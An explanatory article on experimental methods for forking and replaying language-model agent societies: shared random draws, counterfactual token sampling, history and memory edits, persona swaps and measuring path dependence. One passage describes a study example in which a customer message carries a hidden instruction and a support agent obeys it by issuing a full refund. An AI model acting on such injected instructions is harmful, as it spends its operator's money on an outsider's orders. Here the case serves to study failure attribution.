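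Using the same seed for both runs is rarely enough, because one extra draw from a shared random-number stream shifts all the later draws. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) report that most disease models with simple rule-based agents use one shared stream, so paired runs lose most of their correlation after they first differ.

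*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. These extra draws change when people recover and which neighbours they infect, compared with a run without the vaccine.

Their remedy extends the idea of one seed per call by giving every event in the simulation its own seed, such as whether person 12 infects person 40 on day 9. The random number for that event is then the same in both runs, whatever else has happened. Klein and colleagues reached a similar result by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and each agent a fixed place in that stream. For some applications, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by more than a factor of ten.

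The researcher can use the same method for anything the village's own program determines. If the weather draw depends only on the seed and the date, both forks get the same storm on day 87. This works even when the agents run on a hosted model whose sampling nobody outside the company can control. To test it, the researcher can add to one fork a placebo board that no agent sees, but for which the program draws an extra random number every evening. With a fixed rule in place of the model, the two villages should stay identical. If they don't, the draws aren't matched. Buffalo and colleagues caution that passing this test doesn't prove that every draw is matched.

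Sharing draws between forks makes the estimated effect more precise. With independent draws in each fork, the averages still converge on the right effect, as Buffalo and colleagues make clear, but this takes more forks.

### The same luck for every word

Sharing random draws between two language-model calls takes more care, because the board changes the probabilities of the words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, by Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), uses a procedure called Gumbel-max. The software gives every possible token its own random number, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

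chosen token = the *t* with the largest log *p*ₜ + *u*ₜ.

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To work out what the model would have written under other circumstances, the software changes the probabilities and keeps the random numbers.

Take "Tomorrow I will catch" again, and suppose the random numbers for "four", "five" and "six" are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3.

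| | "four" | "five" | "six" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board: 50%, 30%, 20% | −0.49 | −0.10 | −1.91 | "five" |
| Mild effect: 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.31 | −0.10 | −2.60 | "five" |
| Strong effect: 80%, 15%, 5% | −0.02 | −0.80 | −3.30 | "four" |

Ines says "five" without the board, and she still says "five" if the board has only a mild effect. If the effect is strong, she says "four". She could not have switched to "six", because the method replaces a chosen token only with one whose probability has risen relative to the chosen token's. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.

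Over many draws with shared random numbers, the mild effect leaves Ines's word unchanged about 87% of the time. With separate random numbers in the two forks, the words would match only 41% of the time. Sharing random numbers therefore removes a lot of accidental disagreement while the two conversations are still nearly the same.

A short story written by Llama 3 8B shows how briefly two forks can stay alike, even with the same random numbers. The story was about a Captain Lyra who sails in search of a golden island. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, which had no obvious bearing on the plot, and had the model write the rest again. With new random numbers, the text departed from the original after a few words. With the original numbers, the next sentence was identical, and then the stories diverged. Lyra ends up alone and full of regret, while Maeve is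 reunited with a lost love.

They also replaced random words in answers to 2,000 ordinary prompts, using two models. Reusing the random numbers kept the rest of the answer closer to the original on average, but did not keep it identical.

The benefit fades when an extra word in one version puts the random numbers out of step. Giving each call its own seed realigns them at the start of the next message, but that can't help once the messages are about different things. On day 90, a fisher in the treated village may read the board and accuse Tomas of taking too much. Nobody makes that accusation in the control village, so the random draws used to generate it have no counterpart there.

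By then the fishers in the two forks also see different stocks and remember different promises. When the probabilities of their choices are very different, using the same random number does little to make the choices agree. The correlation between the final stocks could be high for forks that last two days and close to zero for forks that last twenty. None of these experiments measured this correlation in a society of language-model agents. A researcher can estimate it from a few pilot pairs and compare the resources needed to share draws with those needed to run more forks.

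Gumbel-max also requires control over the sampler, so it suits models on the researcher's own machine. If the live run didn't save its random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to sample a plausible set that would produce the same text. This method doesn't recover the original numbers, because many sets could have produced that text.

### What would this village have done?

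A researcher whose live village collapsed can't learn from averages whether the board would have saved it, however many forks the averages include.

Suppose that after thousands of forks, the villagers cooperate in exactly half of the villages with the board and exactly half of those without it. The average effect is zero. Two opposite situations fit these figures equally well, so the zero average doesn't show that the board makes no difference to anyone.

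| Out of 100 villages | The board changes none | The board changes all |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with or without the board | 50 | 0 |
| Cooperate only with the board | 0 | 50 |
| Cooperate only without the board | 0 | 50 |
| Never cooperate | 50 | 0 |

Both columns have 50 cooperating villages in each arm. Cases in between are also possible, so the board could have switched anywhere from none to all of the villages.

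A clear average effect narrows the range of possible values for the share of villages the board saves, but doesn't determine the exact share. If the board lowers the chance of collapse from 50% to 30%, it must save at least 20% of villages. It could save as many as 50% if it also ruins 30% that would otherwise have survived. Running more forks would give more precise estimates of the two collapse rates but wouldn't narrow this range.

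Nobody running a medical trial can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Buffalo and colleagues argue that a simulation can avoid this problem by running the same case twice with the same random draw. In their example, a person is infected if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below their risk. If a vaccine lowers the risk from 50% to 30%, a draw below 0.3 means infection either way, a draw from 0.3 to 0.5 means the vaccine prevents infection, and a higher draw means no infection either way. Each person's draw therefore determines whether the vaccine protects them, and the vaccine never causes an infection.

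That answer depends on the rule that connects the draw to the outcome. Suppose that in one program, a village cooperates whenever its draw is below 0.5, with or without the board. A second program uses the same rule without the board, but with the board a village cooperates when its draw is 0.5 or higher. The board changes every village's outcome in the second program and none in the first. But half the villages cooperate in each arm of both programs, so we could not distinguish the programs with any number of separate runs.

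Language models have the same problem with single words. Chatzi and colleagues point out that different samplers can produce every token with the right probability and still disagree about what the model would have written instead. The simple method described earlier divides the range from 0 to 1 into a section for each word. With the same model, prompts and probabilities, the board's mild effect changes Ines's word in 20% of cases under that method and in about 13% under Gumbel-max.

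Gumbel-max also favours repetition, because counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that the model actually produced (*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, 2025). This may be sensible if the fork changes only a captain's name, but it is harder to defend when the change gives the same word a different meaning. If Ines answered "yes" when Tomas asked whether she would fish, the method favours "yes" again in a fork where he asks whether she will stay ashore.

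The simulated village ran on a particular sampler with particular random numbers, so there is a fact about what that program would have done with the board added. This is useful for debugging, because a researcher who saved the random numbers can add the board, reuse the numbers, and trace exactly how the new run departs from the old one. But the result depends partly on the sampling software, since another sampler that gives the same probabilities for every fisher's actions could reverse it. A researcher can report that the board lowered the risk of collapse from 50% to 30% at this checkpoint. To claim that it would have saved this particular village, they also have to name the sampler and explain why its way of matching the two runs is the right one.

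## What can be changed at a fork, and what does each change test?

The harbour board is one change a researcher could make at the end of day 80. They could also introduce a storm, lower one fisher's catch or rewrite a fisher's memories. Each change tests something different, even if the researcher starts from the same checkpoint and measures the same outcome, the fish stock on day 100.

| Change | Example in the village | Question it answers |
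|---|---|---|
| An outside event | A storm kills 12 fish on day 81 | How does the village cope with a sudden loss? |
| A rule | The harbour board lists every catch | Does public information protect the stock? |
| One agent's action | Tomas catches four fish on day 81 instead of six | How much does that decision matter? |
| What an agent remembers | Ines forgets that Tomas broke a promise | Does her memory of it affect the stock? |
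| Who is said to have written a message | The same warning carries Tomas's name instead of Ines's | Do the others respond to the warning or to its author? |
| An agent's persona | A cautious fisher becomes a reckless one | How much does one fisher's character matter from here on? |
| An agent's model | A different model takes over as Ines | What does the takeover do to the village? |

A single change often alters several things at once. A storm removes fish from the sea and also lowers the count the agents see the next morning. To find out how much of their response comes from the lower count alone, the researcher can leave the sea as it is and show a count that is 12 too low. The harbour board, which lists catches, adds text to every morning's prompt and also suggests that someone is watching. Forks with a board that lists only yesterday's weather would help show whether the listed catches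 cause the change in behaviour.

A new persona or model starts from a history it didn't produce. In Gonuguntla's switched forks, for example, one model continued a software repair that another had begun. If Ines's model changes on day 80, the forks don't show how the village would have done with that model from the start. Testing that would require new runs from day 1.

### Changing one step of a run

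Causal Agent Replay, Shah's program for finding the step that made an agent fail, offers five kinds of change. It treats a run as a sequence:

*τ* = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*].

At step *k*, the agent decides from a state *s*ₖ, which here means its instructions, tools and message history. The model draws an action *a*ₖ and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ. At the end, a scoring rule gives the run an outcome *y* between 0 and 1. The researcher changes one thing at step *k* and lets the model make every later decision again:

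- "Resample" draws the action again from the same model.
- "Action" forces the agent to do something specific.
- "Observation" replaces what the environment returned.
- "Context" edits the history that the agent sees.
- "Policy" switches to a different model from step *k* on.

Resampling is a control fork that starts just before step *k*. Erasing a memory or changing a message's author edits the context. None of the five operations directly changes the environment, so an experimenter could use them to tell the fishers about a storm but not to remove any fish.

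Shah uses resampling to find which step caused a bad outcome. In the main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund does the harm, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. To find that earlier step, the program keeps all actions before step *k*, resamples step *k*, and counts how often the run still ends badly.

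Resampling an early step also resamples all the later ones, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, and calls it the point of commitment. This works well if one decision determines the outcome. In the village, though, better weather might still prevent a collapse in a fifth of forks from day 90. Unless the researcher holds the weather fixed, the rule could then place the point of commitment at day 90 or later, even if no fisher had done anything unusual by then.

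Resampling one step at a time also gives misleading results when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose the village collapses only if Ines and Tomas both overfish on day 81, and each independently does so in 30% of new draws. Both overfished in the live run. If the researcher redraws both decisions, the chance of collapse falls from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Redrawing only one lowers it to 30%, a drop of 70 points. The drops from redrawing each decision alone add up to 140 points, which is more than the 91-point drop from redrawing both.

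The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit between the decisions by averaging over the orders in which the researcher could redraw them. The decision redrawn first gets 70 points and the other gets the remaining 21, so each averages 45.5. Shah tested this on an artificial run with two such steps and one irrelevant one. The program estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third.

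That run and another artificial one with a single decisive step are the program's only tests against a known answer. They show that the calculations work on simple cases, but not how often the program finds the right step in real failures, let alone in a society where six agents influence one another.

### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp look more closely at edits to what an agent sees. They name four kinds, and for each they found earlier experiments of varying quality.

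A healed history corrects the agent's past errors, while a counterfactual injection inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary that wasn't there. Sinha and colleagues tested both on a model keeping a running sum. They gave it histories with different error rates and had it continue from turn 100. This isolates the effect of past errors on the model, but the task had no environment that the errors could have damaged.

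A provenance swap keeps the text the same and changes only its supposed source. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, models corrected a wrong claim far more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own reasoning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp put the increase at 23 to 93 percentage points. The claims came from short mathematics and logic problems, and the experiment measured whether the model flagged the error, not whether it then solved the problem.

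In a society, a provenance swap can contradict other agents' memories. If the researcher puts Tomas's name on Ines's warning, Tomas may deny on day 81 that he wrote it, and Ines may say she did. The researcher would have to edit both agents' histories too, or measure only the first response.

The fourth kind of change replaces part of the history with inert or idealised text of the same length. Researchers need the inert version as a placebo when they edit a memory, as in the next example.

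### Forgetting a theft while the fish are still missing

On day 78, Tomas takes 12 more fish than he promised, and admits it the next morning. By the end of day 80, the stock is lower than it would have been, and all six agents remember the theft. The researcher wants to know how much damage it will have done by day 100.

The easiest experiment is to erase the theft from every agent's memory at the day-80 checkpoint. The fish are still missing in this fork, so it tests only the effect of remembering the theft. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of what the agents see while the state of the world at the fork stays the same. The total effect of the theft also includes the effects of the missing fish and of anything else that followed from it.

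Let *Y*(*m*, *f*) be the average stock on day 100, where *m* is 1 if the agents remember the theft and *f* is 1 if the fish are missing. Then

direct effect of remembering = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1), and

total effect of the theft = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0).

Suppose the four averages are as follows:

| | Fish missing | Fish put back |
|---|---|---|
| Theft remembered | 40 | 52 |
| Theft erased | 46 | 60 |

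The village loses 20 fish in total because of the theft, but erasing the memory recovers only 6. A researcher who treated 6 as the full effect of the theft would greatly underestimate the damage. If the researcher first puts the fish back in the sea, erasing the memory recovers 8. The share of the damage caused by remembering is therefore 30% or 40%, depending on which part the researcher undoes first.

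The effect is "direct" only relative to the state at the fork. If forgetting makes the fishers less greedy after day 80 and the stock therefore recovers faster, that faster recovery counts as part of the direct effect.

The fork with the theft erased and the fish missing also starts from a state that the village could not have reached by itself. The agents remember a healthy stock on day 78 and see a much smaller one on day 81, with no storm or large catch to explain it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a combination "off-support". The agents may accuse the wrong person or spend the morning arguing about the count, so the result partly measures how the model reacts to an unexplained loss.

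The theft may also have left traces outside the memory that records it. Ines may have planned revenge, or the program may have condensed several memories into "Tomas can't be trusted". If any agent keeps such a trace, it can tell the others on day 81, so the village may forget the theft for only one night.

To test the effect of the theft itself, the researcher should fork from the end of day 77, before it happened. They force Tomas to take the extra fish in one set of forks and make him keep his promise in the other. Any consequence of his choice can then differ between the two sets, including ones the researcher didn't anticipate.

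If the researcher has no checkpoint from day 77 and can't rebuild one, they can erase the theft and put the fish back at day 80. This estimates the theft's total effect only if they also undo everything else it caused in those three days, such as a larger catch that Ines took in revenge.

Another option is to keep the fish missing and replace the memory of the theft with a memory of a storm that killed the same number. The agents then have a plausible explanation for the low stock, provided the weather record agrees. Comparing these forks would test whether the fishers respond differently to a loss they can blame on Tomas than to one they can blame on nobody, which may be the more interesting question.

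Damage left in the world can greatly reduce how well agents perform, and correcting their record of past mistakes would not repair it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents solved 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct version before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

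### Placebo edits

Erasing the theft from the agents' memories may also shorten their prompts, and the memory program may fill the gap with an older entry that it would otherwise have left out. To separate these side effects from the effect of forgetting, the researcher needs placebo forks, each with an edit of the same length that shouldn't matter.

A placebo edit could, for example, leave the theft in place and replace an unimportant memory, such as a remark about the gulls on day 78, with an equally unimportant one about the tide. Suppose the stock averages 40 fish in control forks, 42 in these placebo forks and 46 when the theft is erased. Editing alone accounts for 2 fish of the 6-fish difference, and forgetting the theft accounts for about 4. In the forks that erase the theft, the researcher should replace it with harmless text of equal length.

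Equal length in the memory file doesn't guarantee equal length in the prompt. If the program selects memories by relevance, it will retrieve the memory of the theft whenever Tomas speaks, but it will rarely retrieve a remark about the tide. The researcher should therefore compare the prompts the model received. Text that has no effect is also hard to find, because a peaceful remark about the tide may suggest that day 78 was peaceful.

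REFLECT, a method by Lin and colleagues for diagnosing failed runs, inserts a message meant to repair the run. As controls, the researchers also tried placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step. However, they ran the main test at a temperature of 0 and the controls at 0.2, so any comparison between them also reflects the difference in temperature.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed but not yet run an experiment that would continue the same restored state with eight versions of the history, including a short one and a long but harmless one. The others would contain corrected, natural or inserted errors, some of them attributed to another agent. All the long versions would match in number of tokens and turns.

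With the planned 288 states, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points. It also aims to show that the effects of some versions differ by no more than 5 percentage points, but 288 states would be too few for that.

### Seventy-eight invented rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced agents' histories as part of *The Memory Curse*, a study of whether language-model agents cooperate better when they can see more of their shared past. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player has an incentive not to. The researchers tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, at a temperature of 0.7.

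Each game could last up to 500 rounds, and the prompt gave the probability of another round as 99%. The agents saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds, and the researchers ran each setting three times. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten.

A longer history contains more past defections, but it also makes the prompt longer. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues ran another experiment with the Trust Game, in which two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. The agents always saw 80 rounds, but the researchers replaced all except the most recent ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. When only two real rounds remained, cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. The more real rounds the agents saw, the less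 cooperation rose.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% in one model and that weaker models recovered less. The 6.9% matches Liu and colleagues' result for Llama-3.3-70B when it writes out its reasoning before each move. With a full 80-round history and no written reasoning, the same model cooperated in every round. The low starting point therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model's memory.

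Because both versions show 80 rounds, the experiment is good evidence that a long prompt alone isn't enough to destroy cooperation. It doesn't show whether the agents recovered because the old defections were gone or because they now saw 78 rounds of perfect cooperation. Another result in the paper suggests that the invented cooperation accounted for much of the recovery. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only about 52% of the time when it saw only two real rounds, but 97.4% of the time when it also saw 78 invented ones. However, the second prompt was also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

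Liu and colleagues don't mention a neutral placebo. One option would be to replace the 78 rounds with real rounds from another pair of players who defected equally often. If cooperation stayed near 7%, the researchers could conclude that swapping in unfamiliar records isn't enough to raise it.

They also don't describe a checkpoint from which both the edited and unedited versions start. If the invented records make the agents cooperate early on, the two real rounds they see will soon be cooperative too, which encourages further cooperation. To test whether a pair that had stopped trusting each other could recover, a researcher would have to fork a collapsed game, say at round 200, and edit the history there.

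In this game, the points in each round depend only on the choices in that round, so the past can affect later rounds only through what the agents see. Editing the record therefore removes all of the past's influence. In the village, the same edit would leave the fish stock depleted, so it could have a much smaller effect.

A related experiment shows how changing one agent's memory affects the others. Liu and colleagues paired a player who saw two rounds of history with one who saw 80. In all five models, the player with the longer memory cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points. In four of the five, the player with the short memory also cooperated less than it did with another short-memory player. With Llama-3.3-70B, the short-memory player's cooperation rate fell from 52% to 32%, although it still saw only two rounds.

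### Swapping memories and personas

Replacing an agent's whole memory can show how much of its character goes with that memory. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* by exchanging memories and personas between agents at saved checkpoints.

Their society has 50 agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory that it writes itself. The agents can post on a public feed, send private messages or talk in group workspaces, and nobody gives them a goal or tells them whom to contact. An agent wakes up when it receives a notification or after 30 minutes without activity. All agents run at a temperature of 0.6 on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model that the researchers host themselves. The researchers ran this society ten times from the same start.

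At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the program saved every agent's persona, memory, conversation history and settings. The researchers then tested a copy of each agent outside the running world, so the tests couldn't influence what happened there. For the swaps, they analysed 40 tasks that produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

The swaps used a separate world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. Alisch and colleagues gave this agent's memory to 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also gave ordinary agents' memories to the authoritarian persona. They repeated each swap at ten checkpoints and measured the resulting agent's distance from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance the authoritarian agent reached.

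| Persona | Memory | Average distance from the ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues say that both swaps moved the recipient about 60% of the way to the donor. Measured from the typical ordinary agent at 0.187, the figures are 59% for memory and 53% for persona. The memory swap had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the difference was small.

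The scale measures how unusual an agent is, not how closely it resembles the donor. An ordinary persona with an authoritarian's memories could score 0.6 by being unusual in a different way from the authoritarian. A two-dimensional plot of the results places the swapped agents between the two groups, which supports the researchers' reading, but the plot leaves out much of the variation in the 105 measures. Measuring how far each agent moved along the line from recipient to donor would be better.

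Memory and persona aren't fully separate either, because the authoritarian agent wrote its own memory, and its persona partly determined what it recorded and how it worded it. An ordinary agent that reads this memory receives some of the authoritarian character along with the experiences. Swapping memories between two ordinary agents would be a useful control, showing how much an agent's answers change when it receives any other agent's memory.

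Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that all twenty pairs share one authoritarian donor, one world and one model. The twenty recipients show that the result doesn't depend on who receives the memory, but not whether another donor's memory would have a similar effect. The donor was chosen for its extreme persona, so it may be a poor guide to milder agents.

### Restarting the world with swapped agents

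An agent that answers test questions differently may not act differently among other agents. Alisch and colleagues therefore restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state and ran each continuation for another 24 hours. One continuation was a control fork. In the others, either the authoritarian agent or one ordinary agent kept its persona but received the other's memory and conversation history.

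| Persona | Memory and conversation history | Actions in 24 hours | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 | 9 |

The ordinary agent stopped acting as soon as it received the authoritarian agent's conversation history. In all 45 of its turns, its reasoning was also worded more like the authoritarian agent's than like its own in the control fork. But the authoritarian agent had already become inactive before the restart, so the history ended in inactivity. A model can easily continue that pattern without taking on the other agent's character.

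The reverse swap is weaker evidence that a recipient behaves like its donor from its next turn on. The authoritarian agent became active again, and its reasoning resembled the donor's in all 43 turns, but it took 4 actions compared with the donor's 49.

Another restart swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Before the swap, Leonard was regularly in contact with Mary, and Jacquelynn with Lakesha. In the control fork, Jacquelynn sent 53 messages to other agents, all to Lakesha. With Leonard's memories and history, she sent 1,148, of which 10% went to Lakesha and 37% to Leonard's former contacts. Mary sent Leonard 574 messages in the control fork, but after the swap she sent him none and sent Jacquelynn 30.

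Leonard's account still followed Mary's because the researchers had not exchanged the agents' follow lists. He therefore kept seeing her posts and sent her 272 messages, although his new memories came from an agent whose regular contact was Lakesha. As in the missing fish example, his memories and his surroundings came from different histories.

Each restart had only one fork per swap and one control, with no fixed seeds, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. The largest ones are unlikely to be, especially when they fit the donor's past so closely.

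## How much of the outcome did the earlier history fix?

Suppose that ten control forks from day 80 all end with an almost empty sea. Collapse was then already very likely at day 80, but the forks don't show whether it was likely from the start. Another village with the same six fishers and the same first morning, but different random draws, might reach day 80 with a full sea, and all ten of its forks might end with one too. To find out how much the first 80 days matter, the researcher has to run several histories from the start and fork each at day 80.

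Path dependence is the degree to which later outcomes depend on which earlier history happened to occur. The researcher can measure it by splitting the variance of the outcome in two. Let *Y* be the stock on day 100 and *S*ₜ the state at the end of day *t*. Across many villages that all start from the same day 1,

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *S*ₜ]) + E[Var(*Y* | *S*ₜ)].

The term Var(E[*Y* | *S*ₜ]) is the variance between histories. It is large if some villages reach day *t* with good prospects and others with bad ones. The other term is the variance between forks of one history, averaged over all histories. Path dependence at day *t* is the share that lies between histories:

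*R*(*t*) = Var(E[*Y* | *S*ₜ]) / Var(*Y*).

For example, half of the villages might reach day 80 in a state that leads to an average final stock of 60, and the other half in a state that leads to an average of 40. The variance between histories is then 10² = 100. If the final stock has a standard deviation of 10 across forks of the same village, the variance between forks is also 100, so *R*(80) is 0.5.

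*R* describes what happens if nobody changes anything, so a high *R* doesn't mean that it is too late to intervene. A village whose control forks all collapse may still recover when the researcher puts up the harbour board. *R* is also specific to one outcome. The first 80 days might largely determine the fish stock on day 100 but have almost no effect on who speaks first that morning.

### Why the share can't fall

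All the villages start from the same state, so *R*(0) is 0. On day 100 the state includes the final stock, so *R*(100) is 1. Between those days *R* can only rise or stay level.

To see why, let *M*ₜ = E[*Y* | *S*ₜ]. This is the best possible forecast of the final stock for someone who knows the whole state on day *t*. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts that might be made tomorrow:

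*M*ₜ = E[*M*ₜ₊₁ | *S*ₜ].

If tomorrow's forecast were going to be higher on average, today's should already be higher. Splitting the variance of tomorrow's forecast in the same way as before gives

Var(*M*ₜ₊₁) = Var(*M*ₜ) + E[Var(*M*ₜ₊₁ | *S*ₜ)].

The last term is an average of variances, so it can't be negative. The variance of the forecasts therefore never shrinks from one day to the next. Dividing by Var(*Y*), which is the same every day, gives *R*(*t* + 1) ≥ *R*(*t*).

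*R* does not fall even if a disaster wipes out the differences between villages, because it measures how well the final outcome can be predicted from the current state, not how different the villages look at the time. Suppose the program resets every sea and every memory on day 90. The first 89 days then have no influence on day 100, so *R* is 0 until the reset and starts to rise only afterwards.

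The rule applies to the average over villages, so a single village can become less predictable. For example, a village on course for a stock of about 60 might have a quarrel on day 85 that makes anything from 10 to 70 possible.

The proof also assumes that *S*ₜ₊₁ contains everything that affects what follows. A checkpoint that loses undelivered messages or the position of the weather generator violates this assumption. If the measured *R* drops between day 60 and day 80 by more than sampling error, the researcher should look for a fault in the day-80 checkpoint.

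It often helps to check which part of the state accounts for *R*. If the fish stock on day 80 explains 45% of the variance in the final stock, and the whole state explains 50%, then promises, grudges and everything else add only 5 percentage points. A simple simulation of the fish would have predicted the outcome almost as well as the full state. If the stock explains only 10%, most of the path dependence comes from other parts of the state, probably the agents' memories.

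### Two forks from each history

The simplest estimate of *R*(*t*) needs only two control forks from each history, with different seeds. *R*(*t*) is the correlation between their outcomes across histories. Once the state is given, the two forks are independent draws with the same mean, so the only thing that can make them vary together is the state they share:

Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₂) = Var(E[*Y* | *S*ₜ]).

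The live run can serve as one of the two, provided that the researcher didn't choose the village because of how it ended.

With more than two forks per history, it is better to use all of them. Let *B* be the variance between histories, *W* the variance between forks of one history, and *n* the number of forks from each. The averages of the histories vary by more than *B*, because each average still contains some luck from its own forks:

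variance of the history averages = *B* + *W*/*n*.

Suppose a researcher runs ten forks from each of ten histories. The history averages have a variance of 110, and the variance among forks of the same history is 100. Then *B* is about 110 − 100/10 = 100, and *R* is about 0.5. With only two forks per history, the variance of the averages would be about 150, so a researcher who forgot the correction would put *B* at about 150 instead of 100 and overstate path dependence.

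This estimate is imprecise even with 100 forks, mainly because there are only ten histories. If the outcomes are roughly normal, the 95% interval for *R* runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

A researcher who wants to know when the outcome became fixed can fork the same histories at several times. With 40 villages, each run to day 100 and forked once at days 20, 40, 60 and 80, this takes

40 × (100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20) = 12,000 village-days.

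The estimates might be 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.50. The researcher would then look at what happened between days 40 and 60, since events before then and for some time after did little to determine the outcome.

### Frozen bacteria and parallel music charts

Biologists have been restarting histories from saved states for much longer. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that began as identical copies in 1988. The bacteria live on glucose, in a medium that also contains citrate, which they normally can't use. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use citrate. It was still the only one after 30 years, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

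Citrate use may have evolved in only one of the twelve populations because it required an extremely rare mutation, which any of them might have had at any time, or because something in that population's past had made the step easier. Blount tested this by thawing samples from the whole length of that population's history and letting them evolve again. If a rare mutation were the only explanation, citrate users would have been equally likely to appear from every starting point. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, they appeared much more often in the samples from later generations in all three of his experiments.

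These experiments follow the forecast *M*ₜ along one history and find that it rises. They can't give *R*(*t*), which would also require restarting the other eleven populations. They do separate two things often conflated as "contingency", an outcome's dependence on the preceding state and the different outcomes that can arise from the same state. These are the two terms of the variance split, and *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* explains that *E. coli* researchers distinguish them.

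The other precedent used people and no saved states. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported on 14,341 visitors to a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The program assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

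The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For comparison, they split the visitors who saw no download counts into two random halves 1,000 times and measured the same difference. Songs' shares differed more between the worlds with visible counts than between the random halves. In a second experiment, the page listed songs in order of popularity, which strengthened the social signal, and the difference between worlds grew. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

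Market shares would differ a little between any two groups of people, so the comparison with visitors who saw no counts is needed to isolate the extra difference caused by visitors influencing one another. But Salganik and colleagues couldn't say when a song's success became fixed, because a market of people can't be saved halfway through and run again. A society of language-model agents can be.

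### Ten runs of the same fifty agents

Alisch and colleagues, whose memory and persona swaps appeared in the previous section, ran their main society ten times without fixing random seeds. The ten worlds began identically and differed only through sampling and the timing of the agents' turns. Blount (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, calls the biological version of this design a parallel replay experiment.

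Of 37 measures of the society, 32 were stable across the ten worlds. The test for stability was lenient, since it required only that a measure's standard deviation between worlds be less than 0.71 times its average. A measure that averaged 10 could have a standard deviation of 7. Most measures varied much less than that, and the median standard deviation among the 31 that the researchers plotted was 17% of the average. For example, agents in a typical world returned 82% of direct-message contacts, and the standard deviation between worlds was only 3 percentage points.

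The five measures that failed are less informative than they seem. One is the tendency of agents to contact others from the same region, which was close to zero in all worlds, so even a small variation would be large relative to the average.

The answer is different if we ask which agents ended up together. Most conversations died out, but in each world about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs stayed in touch for at least seven hours in a row. Once a pair had done so, it stayed in contact from one hour to the next about 81% of the time, while a pair that had fallen silent resumed contact in only 1.4% of hours.

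If every pair had the same chance of lasting, about 3.5 pairs would recur in four or more of the ten worlds, but 23 did. Part of the excess arises because some agents are more sociable and so form more lasting pairs in every world. To allow for this, Alisch and colleagues shuffled the partners within each world while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners. After shuffling, an average of 12.2 pairs recurred in four or more worlds, and 97.5% of shuffles gave 18 or fewer. Some pairs of personas therefore do seem to suit each other.

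The earlier history had a real but small effect on which pairs of agents lasted. Based on the published counts, any two worlds that began identically shared on average about 9 of their 81 lasting pairs, so roughly nine in ten lasting pairs in one world were absent from the other. The agents' sociability alone would produce an overlap of between 7 and 8 pairs, and pure chance about 5. A researcher could predict from one run how many lasting pairs the next would have, but not which agents would form them.

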